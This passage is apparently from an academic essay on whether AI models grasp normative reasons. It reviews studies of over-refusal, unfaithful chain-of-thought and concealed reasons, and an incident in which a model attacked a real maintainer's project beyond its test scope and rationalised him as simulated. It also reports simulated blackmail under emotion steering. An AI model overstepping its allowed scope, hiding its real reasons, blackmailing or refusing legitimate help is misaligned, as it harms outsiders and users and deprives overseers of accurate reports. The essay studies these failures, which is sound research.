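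The researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem immediately. They then collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models gave usable help with 24.6 per cent of the requests about defective rules and 4.2 per cent of the control requests. For the rest of the defective-rule requests, they refused or offered sympathy and alternatives that didn't do what the user had asked.

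The versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 8 to 11 per cent of the requests about defective rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of them, but also with 33.5 per cent of the control requests. Lazar overstates slightly in describing Grok as undiscriminating, because the difference between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, larger than the average of about 20. Its main fault is helping far too often when a rule is fair. Pattison and colleagues judged that Claude and Gemini did best, although no model both helped often against bad rules and helped rarely against good ones.

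Some of these refusals were justified. An automatic check found that 57 per cent of the requests about defective rules called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models also failed to help with 60 per cent of the remaining requests, so danger explains only some of the refusals. A model also has only the user's account, and a cautious adviser might want to know more before helping someone to break a rule.

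The refusals are poor evidence that models can't recognise a bad rule. Models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5 per cent of the cases with defective rules, compared with 4.5 per cent of the control cases. Human reviewers thought that the AI judge gave credit for such discussion too readily, so 57.5 per cent is probably too high, and a model can discuss the question without answering it correctly. Still, the difference suggests that models often notice that something is wrong with a rule and decline to help anyway. Lazar blames post-training and, in OpenAI's case, the company's written instructions for model behaviour. If he is right, the models mainly lack practical rather than analytical competence.

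### Norms that settle what a speaker means

Models need to notice norms to understand some ordinary requests. Suppose somebody in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. She means the clean one if she is about to make a drink, but probably a dirty one if she is washing up. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether models can use norms in this way.

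They first showed 120 such scenes to 210 people. They kept the 51 in which the object that fitted the norm won or tied the vote, then generated 9,000 variations of these by changing the objects and settings. Each scene involved one of seven norms or one of two conflicts between norms, such as whether to clear up a hazard before dealing with dirty dishes.

GPT-4.1, the best of twelve mostly small models, chose the expected object 57 per cent of the time when given only the description. Adding a description in formal logic raised this only to 59.6 per cent. When the researchers also listed the norms, it rose to 99.6 per cent. The average for all the models rose from 44 to 70.5 per cent with the list. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models can follow such norms when told about them, but don't have a strong grasp of them otherwise.

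The human results make this conclusion less secure. Participants could select several objects, and across the nine groups of scenes, only 31 to 65 per cent of their responses selected the expected object alone, even though the researchers had removed the scenes where another object was more popular. The range rises to 71 to 92 per cent if it includes responses that selected the expected object along with others. So a model that chose a different object may sometimes have made a reasonable guess about an unclear request. The list of norms also revealed which considerations the researchers regarded as decisive.

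GPT-4.1's near-perfect score shows that it could apply a norm to a scene once it knew which norms counted. It struggled to recognise without help which norm mattered, and Kilov's models had a similar difficulty with noisy cases.

### Whether preferences rise with the reasons

A model could handle each case sensibly and still make judgements that don't fit together. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested for this by strengthening a reason step by step. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

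Suppose a model must choose between giving a village clean water on some days of the week and reopening a town's museum, and the number of days varies in seven steps. The researchers' real examples also had seven steps, which they called a *ladder*. They asked about each step 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. The table shows how often two imaginary models choose the water.

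| Days of clean water | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, choices out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Second model, choices out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

A model passes if its preference for the water never falls along the row as the water supply improves. The first model passes, but the second fails because it chooses five days of water less often than four.

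Ajayi and colleagues compared each of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, giving 3,000 such rows per model. A model's score is the percentage of rows that pass, so a higher score means greater coherence. Lazar's essay describes the score as the percentage of violations, but that would make the worst model the most coherent. Lazar reports that GLM 4.5 Base, a model without post-training, scored 10 per cent, while the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent.

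Letting a model reason before answering improved its score more than making it larger did. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of three related models, scored 25 per cent without reasoning and 58 per cent with it. The middle-sized model's score rose from 54 to 74 per cent, and the largest model's from 41 to 59 per cent.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one about 97 per cent of the time, according to Lazar, so the failures don't show that the models misunderstood the ladders. A model may prefer five days of clean water to four, yet choose five days over the museum less often than it chooses four days over the museum. If it usually chooses four days over the museum but the museum over five days, its preferences are circular, since it also prefers five days to four.

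The score can be too harsh or too lenient. One small dip counts as much as a complete reversal, so a fairly coherent model can score badly. But a model that always chose the museum would pass without responding to the water supply at all, because its row would stay flat and its preference for the water would never fall. A high score also doesn't show that a model's values are good, since someone could be perfectly coherent in caring only about money.

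Lazar admits that people are often incoherent too, but he thinks AI systems should meet a higher standard because others need to predict what they will do in new situations. His group found that models were more coherent about subjects close to those covered in post-training. He suggests, though he has not yet tested this, that post-training may give a model a stable character only for those subjects, and that elsewhere its answers reflect the many conflicting voices in its pretraining text. If he is right, a model's good answers to everyday dilemmas would be poor evidence of how well it would judge unfamiliar ones.

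## Whether the reasons a model states are the reasons it acts on

A model can write a good argument for an answer that it would have given anyway. Suppose a woman hears pattering at her window and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, mentioning that she would love an excuse to use her new one. The model recommends the umbrella and cites the pattering as its reason. If it relied on the pattering, its advice should change when she finds that the sound came from a sprinkler. If her remark decided its answer, the advice may stay the same.

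A system can respond to something without being able to report it, so whether the model could tell her what decided the matter is a separate question. It is also unclear whether a model acts on the reasons it accepts. A model packing her bag might agree that the sprinkler has removed the reason for an umbrella but pack one anyway.

### What people know about their own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport why they did something. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best pair. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

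Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such cases infer the cause of their choice from common beliefs about why people choose things, rather than observing it. Outsiders who only hear about the situation therefore tend to offer the same explanations.

In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained a choice they had never made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations *confabulation*.

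People would often fail to act for reasons if doing so required knowing all the causes of their choices. In the stocking experiment, position decided the choice between pairs of equal quality, but quality could still have mattered to the shoppers, who would presumably have rejected a pair with a hole in it. A fairer standard, for people and machines alike, requires only that the considerations an agent cites usually affect what it does, and that the agent can accept evidence that on some occasion they didn't.

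### Cues that change an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. To test for faithfulness, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

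In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether the models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

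*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. The rates at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer.

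These figures depend on how researchers count. Three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword search, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted relying on it.

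The strongest models are harder to assess because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* points out. Future models may also produce less reasoning to read, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining solve more problems without visible reasoning.

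Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They had small models answer each question many times and measured how often at least one of several explanations mentioned the hint. For the professor's hint, one model's rate was nearly 90 per cent with 16 attempts.

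That result is less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its explanations, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is already

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

So the model could pass this test and still leave out the hint nearly nine times in ten. When the hint was a mark beside the right option or a hidden label, the rate barely rose with more attempts, which suggests the models seldom mention such cues at all.

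Zaman and Srivastava's more important finding is that part of a hint's influence can pass through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write an argument for B that it would not otherwise have written, and that argument might then lead it to answer B.

An influence that a model mentions isn't necessarily a good reason for its answer. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) gave nine models nudges towards better or worse answers and scored how selective they were, with 1 meaning that they followed both kinds equally. The models scored 1.58 on factual questions but only 1.04 on moral ones, where more capable models were no more selective. In 82 per cent of the moral reasoning analysed, the models made the nudge part of their argument. Such reasoning may show what influenced a model, but the model has still treated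 the nudge as a moral reason.

### Planting a reason and asking about it

Researchers can test more directly whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2025 that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in models' mathematical reasoning had minimal effect on the answer. The remaining steps did affect it, and a step that researchers insert can have a large effect.

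In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave out an item the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The reason was either extreme (the model hates humans, and Einstein was one) or plausible (pseudoscientists have misused his name). Afterwards they asked the models why the item was missing.

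| Model | Lists the item normally (%) | Lists it after the extreme reason (%) | Lists it after the plausible reason (%) | Later reports the extreme reason (%) | Later reports the plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The planted reasons clearly changed the answers, but the models usually gave other explanations, such as a wish to include a variety of fields. (The reporting rates seem to cover all the answers, including those that listed the item after all. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have reported the plausible reason in up to 63 per cent of the cases where it mattered.)

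These explanations only partly resemble those of the man who praised the earrings, because he didn't know that the experimenter had swapped the photographs. Qwen3-235B reported the plausible reason four times as often as the extreme one, so ignorance can't fully explain its answers. It seems to have left out the extreme reason partly because that reason was shameful, which is closer to concealment than to confabulation. Hao and colleagues also found that internal patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active during the false explanations. However, a model might reasonably hesitate to claim a hatred of humans that somebody else had inserted.

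Other experiments test whether models have any access to their internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a particular concept to a running model and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

Lindsey also put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier internal states, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its reply therefore depended partly on those states, not only on the text. The experiment shows limited introspection and a confabulated reason in the same answer.

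Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested reports about reasons more directly in the same year. They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between things like flats and holidays according to randomly generated priorities, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The training examples contained only choices, but the models could then state with some accuracy how much weight they gave each feature. Further training made their reports more accurate, including those about other decisions.

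Because the priorities were random, an outsider could not have guessed them from common sense, so the models must have had some better source of information. This addresses the worry that Nisbett and Wilson raised about people. It is good evidence that a model can report what it weighs, although Hao's experiment suggests that it often won't.

### Changing a concept inside a model

Researchers can also look for normative concepts inside a model without relying on its reports. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. If the lists for morally good and bad actions differ in a consistent way, that difference defines a *direction*. Researchers can push the model along it, as in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026):

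h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original list, v is the direction, and α sets the strength of the push. If v carries a concept of wrongness that the model uses, pushing along it should change what the model judges to be wrong and perhaps what it does.

Finding a direction in a model's activations that tracks a concept doesn't show that the direction affects the model's answers. The sound of a car's engine reveals its speed, but muffling the sound won't slow the car. Pushing the activations along the direction can change answers just by disturbing the model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of equally strong pushes in random directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that removing the direction for one moral concern damaged text about that concern most, but calls the result preliminary because the experiment lacked such a comparison.

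The models Liga studied used the same components for moral and other evaluations, but also had a direction for whether something was a moral matter at all. Steering the models along this direction made them more likely to call a subject moral, by 6 to 39 percentage points, without specifically changing their moral judgements. So whether a model classifies a question as moral is partly separate from how it answers the question.

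*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some models mix up moral, grammatical and economic goodness. Reversing the direction for morality made the models' moral ratings match people's less closely, but removing it gave no reliable result. Such overlap need not be a defect, since people use "good" and "ought" for all three. But a model that judged an act worse because its description was ungrammatical would be responding to the wrong reason.

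Some interventions on a model's internal representations also change its choices. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), changing how models represented a history of good or bad deeds shifted their later choices as intended in seven of eight models. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found separate directions for reasoning from rules and reasoning from consequences in a small model. Steering the model along these directions changed its answers about as much as rewording the question did. The directions may therefore represent how a question is framed rather than a reason the model accepts.

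*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that disrupting what makes a model refuse requests had no clear effect on moral judgement in OLMo and Qwen models, but reduced the accuracy of a Llama model's moral judgements from 75 to 60 per cent. In some models, then, moral judgement and refusal depend on largely separate processes. Such a model could keep making sound moral judgements even if they no longer affected what it did.

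### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and it described him as part of the simulation.

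In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case without internet access. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier progress, and they added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. They let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the attack in others.

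After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even after all 16 additions. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

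Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about the harm. When Mythos 5 did reason about it, it often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file isn't evidence either way.

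Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", partly because all the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person and one would expect bad arguments to favor the false answer to any question. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 argued worse than less capable models from the same company, and that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

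The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 attempted a complete attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the others in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually said that its results were fabricated, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mainly cited a practical obstacle, whereas Claude Opus 5 mainly said that attacking was harmful or outside its task. A model that holds back only because its plan won't work isn't acting on the reason against attacking, even though its behaviour conforms to that reason.

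### Weakness of will

People also do things they would call wrong if asked. When a person acts against their own judgement about what is best, philosophers call it *akrasia*, or weakness of will. A smoker may light a cigarette while thinking that he shouldn't. Nobody concludes that he doesn't understand "should", because his judgement affects him in other ways. He feels regret, hides the packet from himself, and sometimes manages to stop.

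Mythos 5 called the attack harmful when answering a question in one run, but carried out the attack in a separate run. While attacking, it usually either ignored the harm or persuaded itself that there was none. Richard Holton describes a similar pattern in people, who often change their judgement before giving in to temptation. A dieter, for example, decides that a slice of birthday cake doesn't count, so he isn't acting against what he thinks at the time when he eats it.

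Aristotle compared people who have knowledge but aren't using it to drunks reciting the verses of Empedocles. A drunk may know what the verses mean, but reciting them doesn't show that he does. Similarly, a model's correct answer to "Would this harm a real person?" is weak evidence that the model will take the harm into account when nobody asks.

When an agent acts against its own judgement, that is only weak evidence that it lacks understanding if the judgement guides it on other occasions and something identifiable pushed it to act otherwise this time. For Mythos 5, the obvious candidate is pressure to finish the task, since training often rewards finishing. The model was also able to stop, continuing in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section to the summary that told it not to attack.

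But that result also makes the gap more serious, because an instruction changed what the model did while 16 pieces of evidence that it was about to harm a real person did not. In this kind of task, the model's judgement that the attack was harmful appears to have played no part in guiding its actions, a role many philosophers consider essential to the concept *ought*. This conclusion does not extend to every kind of task, since training models on ethical advice changed what they did as agents in Kutasov's experiments.

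Researchers could learn more by asking Mythos 5 about the harm in the middle of a run and then letting it continue. If it stopped after answering, it probably had the relevant knowledge and needed only a reminder. If it attacked while still agreeing that a real person would suffer, it would be more like the weak-willed smoker. If it also ignored such answers in tasks where it had nothing to gain from the harm, that would be strong evidence that it didn't understand the concept. It would then be using "harmful" purely descriptively, as the anthropologist uses "wrong".

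## Whether understanding reasons requires consciousness or responsibility

Claude Mythos 5 said an attack would harm a real person, yet it carried out the attack. A later model might not have this fault. It would stop when it concluded that an action was wrong. It would withdraw "It's raining" when it learned about the sprinkler, but not when it learned that the window frame was blue. It would accurately report what decided its answer, and researchers who examined its internal workings would confirm the report. Some philosophers would still say it doesn't understand reasons, because nobody can hold it responsible, because it feels nothing, or because it has never made its norms its own.

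### Standing behind one's words

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build on Brandom's account of assertion. In outline, they argue:

1. To assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for justifying what one has said.
2. Only a moral agent, which others can hold responsible for its actions, can take on this responsibility.
3. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible.
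4. Therefore, machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs alone give nobody a reason to believe anything.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't be responsible because of what it means to hold someone responsible. On their account, it must make sense to think that the wrongdoer feels remorse, that we could punish him, which involves suffering, and that we would feel remorse ourselves if we had blamed him unjustly. We must also be able to distinguish remorse from mere irritation at the consequences, which we do by attending to people's faces and tone of voice. A machine that looks like a filing cabinet gives us no such cues. Following Wittgenstein, they argue that if nobody could ever tell real remorse from fake remorse in a machine, the distinction has no content when applied to machines.

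This relies too much on faces. Some people are born unable to move theirs, but their friends can still tell whether they are sorry by whether they make amends. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that such evidence counts only because we already regard these people as capable of remorse. But then their case depends on an attitude that people might one day extend to machines. Sparrow and Flenady accept that their account is controversial, and say that any other good reason to deny that machines are responsible would support their argument equally well.

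A bigger problem is that "responsible" has two meanings. Someone who says that it is raining is *answerable* for her claim if she has to give a reason for it or withdraw it. She is *blameworthy* if others may resent or punish her for it. Brandom's account of assertion requires her to be answerable, whereas remorse and punishment concern blame. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two by pointing out that people criticise careless claims, feel ashamed of missing an obvious detail, and sometimes face punishment for professional malpractice. But a five-year-old can withdraw a claim when she learns that her information was unreliable, even though no court would punish her for making it.

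The argument therefore supports a conclusion about accountability more than one about reasoning. If a program misses a tumour, blaming the program is pointless, so a doctor or a company should answer for having relied on it. The program may still be able to distinguish good evidence of a tumour from bad.

Sparrow and Flenady draw the stronger conclusion. They compare a machine's outputs to the words of Brandom's parrot, which have no conceptual content. A person who has found a machine reliable can vouch for it, but she is then the one making the claim. If someone challenges her, "the machine said so" is only an excuse. She has to explain why she trusts the machine.

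Sparrow and Flenady argue partly that understanding must show in action. Brandom describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and fleeing, so she doesn't grasp what she has said. Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light. This was a fair point about a chatbot, but it has less force against agents that act on their conclusions. It has none against the imagined model, where they would have to rely on the claim about blame.

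### Feeling and moral understanding

Brandom distinguishes *sentience* from *sapience*. Merely sentient creatures, such as pigs, perceive their surroundings and respond to them. Sapient creatures make judgements that they are responsible for justifying. This definition of sapience does not mention experience, so a machine might be sapient without being sentient. In a recent paper cited in *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026), Simonelli defends this possibility using a theory of understanding like Brandom's.

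Outside Brandom's work, "sentience" usually means the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. *Phenomenal consciousness* is broader and covers any experience that there is something it is like to have, such as seeing a square. Many philosophers think that moral reasons, at least, are beyond a being that has no experiences:

1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand why things like pain matter.
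2. An agent that has never felt anything cannot understand this.
3. Machines have never felt anything.
4. Therefore, machines cannot act for moral reasons.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects the claim that understanding requires feeling. She argues that four capacities a moral agent needs can each exist without phenomenal consciousness.

- **Action.** Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which needn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard without having any particular feeling.
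- **Moral concepts.** A being that never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. But it could still know that those in pain want it to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Suppose the shorter way home would involve injuring a bystander. An agent has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against going that way, and choose its route accordingly. Information can do this work without a pang of sympathy.
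- **Moral understanding.** Semler borrows Alison Hills's list of abilities, which include explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of them mentions feeling.

*Sentimentalists* hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can use "wrong" correctly without being able to tell when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares a person without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences sighted people make about colour, but he thinks she cannot grasp why some colours calm people, because that depends on how the colours look.

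Semler replies that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that missing some inferences doesn't deprive her of the concept *red*. Rodogno's own standard also doesn't rule out a machine, because one can know when guilt is appropriate without feeling guilty, just as a judge can decide whether a defendant ought to be ashamed without feeling ashamed. To exclude machines, the sentimentalist must also claim that nobody could learn when guilt is appropriate without ever having felt it.

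Elisa Aaltola uses the case of psychopaths to argue that moral agency requires shared feeling. She says they are good at working out what others feel but don't share those feelings. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their other problems with governing themselves may explain their failures.

Carissa Véliz defends a more modest requirement. An agent must have *some* sense of what pleasure and pain are, but it need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler objects that our own experience contributes less to our understanding than we suppose. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and we understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine being one. The octopus is a poor example for this objection, since Véliz could reply that we understand the wrong *because* we know what pain is and believe that the octopus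 feels it too.

Semler admits that everyone in her examples is conscious, so her claim that understanding can exist without experience is partly speculative. Still, Véliz has to say what an agent without feelings would get wrong. If it would misjudge how bad an injury is compared with a delay, for example, the imagined model would have failed a test. If it would get nothing wrong, feeling may be how humans come to understand morality without being part of what they understand.

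It is also uncertain whether machines lack feelings. Functionalists hold that a state counts as mental because of what it does, not what it is made of. On some functionalist theories, a machine whose states did everything that human feelings do would have feelings. A functionalist could therefore accept that moral understanding requires feeling and still count the imagined model as a moral agent.

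### Desperation and blackmail

According to Goldenberg and Gross's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity and frustration, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations track the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model does. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers strengthened the representation of desperation and suppressed that of calm, the rate rose to 72 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

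Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They leave open whether it feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these are emotions even in the functional sense. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions, prepares the body for action, and lasts for a while before fading. They argue that Claude's representations only change what it writes, as any other feature of the conversation would. They also point out that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent pattern in Claude looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear.

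Their point about consistency is weak, since they accept that a machine's emotions could take a different physical form from ours, and that form might be more regular. Their point about attention is better, but it is an empirical claim and they report no measurements. In a language model, the effect of each part of the text on the next word already varies with the context. Researchers could check whether strengthening desperation makes the model neglect parts of the text unrelated to the threat, and whether the effect outlasts the threat.

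The study also leaves open a more basic question for sentimentalists, which is whether the model's moral judgements depend on something like emotion. The blackmail rates measure what the model did, not what it judged to be wrong, and a desperate person may steal while knowing that stealing is wrong. A more relevant experiment would suppress the model's representations of guilt and indignation. If the model then treated cruelty as no worse than bad table manners, but still reasoned well about other subjects, its moral judgements would depend on something like emotion. This result would still not show that the model felt guilt or indignation.

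### Being able to reject a norm

A soldier who follows a rule only because he fears punishment hasn't accepted the rule as his own. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that this matters for machines:

1. An agent deserves moral praise only if it *endorses* moral rules, treating them as binding in themselves.
2. An agent that endorses rules in this way must be able to examine them and reject them.
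3. Therefore, a machine whose makers have left it unable to reject its rules deserves no praise for following them.

Podschwadek illustrates endorsement with MU14, a maintenance robot that finds Frank, a drunken colleague, blocking a doorway. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway, but also that doing so is morally impermissible. A third belief, that it is right to let the moral belief override the practical one, makes the robot a moral agent. A robot that merely feared being dismantled would also leave Frank alone, but it would lack this third belief.

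Because MU14 can examine its rules, it may find that they conflict or don't cover some situations. It might then improve them or stop caring about them. A robot that couldn't help obeying its rules would be good only in the way a tool is good. Podschwadek concludes that manufacturers may have to choose between a machine that is safe and one that deserves praise.

This argument is about praise, and an agent could understand a reason without deserving credit for acting on it. But the argument also bears on understanding, because someone who could never see that a rule had lost its point would not fully understand the reason for it. For example, the rule against running by the pool loses its point when the tiles are dry.

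"Able to reject" needs some care, however, because a kind person may be unable to bring herself to torture anyone, and nobody thinks this makes her opposition to torture less her own. Her conviction is her own if it doesn't rest on fear or mere habit and she could recognise any good argument against it. Podschwadek accepts something close to this, since he says people mostly act from habit and need only be *able* to question what they have learned.

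An agent can also reject a rule in thought without breaking it. A civil servant may consider a regulation unjust, say so, and argue for its repeal, but apply it in the meantime. A machine designed this way could examine all its moral beliefs while its makers limited how it could act on them. This makes Podschwadek's choice between safety and praise less stark, though the machine would still follow the rejected rule for some other reason, such as respect for a legitimate procedure.

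Endorsement is hard to verify because training can instil the third belief as easily as the other two. The dispatcher model that Baines and colleagues trained kept endorsing its egalitarian charter in conversation after it had largely stopped following the charter. Better evidence would be a model that follows a norm even when breaking it would be rewarded, but gives it up when shown that it rests on a mistake.

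### The reply to arguments from lack

All these arguments have the form "a machine cannot have F, because F requires L and machines lack L". Cappelen and Dever call the exchange that follows a "Game of Lacks" and describe three general replies.

The first reply is that L isn't needed, because any condition on thinking or speaking has to allow for the whole range of people who clearly do both. A condition that excludes people with immobile faces, for example, fails. The second reply is that L is present in an unfamiliar form. For instance, a language model might perceive the world through text, by way of the people who wrote it.

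The third reply reverses the argument. Suppose the police have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If Smith has signed a confession, and the only evidence that he has no gun is that most people in the area don't have one, the police should conclude that he has one. If a careful search has found no gun, and the main evidence against Smith is that he owed Jones money, they should reconsider whether he shot Jones.

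Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Following their strategy, Cappelen and Dever would answer that the outputs obviously do mean something, so if meaning requires intentions, the models have them. As their own example shows, this answer works only if the claim that the outputs mean something has better support than the claim that the models lack intentions. Someone who doubts that the outputs mean anything will not accept the starting point.

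Turning an argument round also becomes less reliable with each step. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that a model has desires, and 60 per cent sure that having desires requires feeling pleasure. The lowest probability she can consistently give to the model's feeling pleasure is

0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5.

Cappelen and Dever consider this inference from desire to pleasure, but only as a last resort. They first point out that people often want things without enjoying them, such as running another 50-kilometre race. This is the better answer, because a model's apparent desires are much stronger evidence that desire doesn't require pleasure than that the model is enjoying itself.

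Likewise, the imagined model's success would be a good reason to doubt that understanding reasons requires a human body or liability to punishment, but not a good reason to conclude that the model suffers.

### Persons and beings that can suffer

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether AI systems could be *persons*, whereas most discussion of whether these systems matter morally concerns sentience. They use a sense of "person" that John Rawls developed for societies whose members disagree about religion and philosophy. For Rawls, a person has two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is worthwhile in life. He holds that having both is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society.

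Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither of Rawls's two moral powers requires sentience. They describe the first as a general kind of normative competence, which includes acting *from* principles and not merely in accordance with them. They think Rawls was worried about people who comply only while it suits them. On their reading, an agent acts from a principle if it would keep to it even when breaking it was to its advantage, which doesn't require an inner feeling of commitment. Researchers could test whether a system meets this condition by putting it in the majority in some votes and in the minority in others.

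Such steadiness is not enough by itself, because a machine that could never question its principles would pass this test and still fail Podschwadek's.

As for the second power, an artist may devote her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and Rawls would have no grounds for denying that she has a conception of the good. A machine without feelings could similarly aim to advance science, and it would benefit from money for research. Critics can object that nothing is good *for* something that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that it would be paternalistic to overrule an agent about its own good because of a disputed theory of welfare. But this answer assumes that the machine has a good of its own, which the critics deny.

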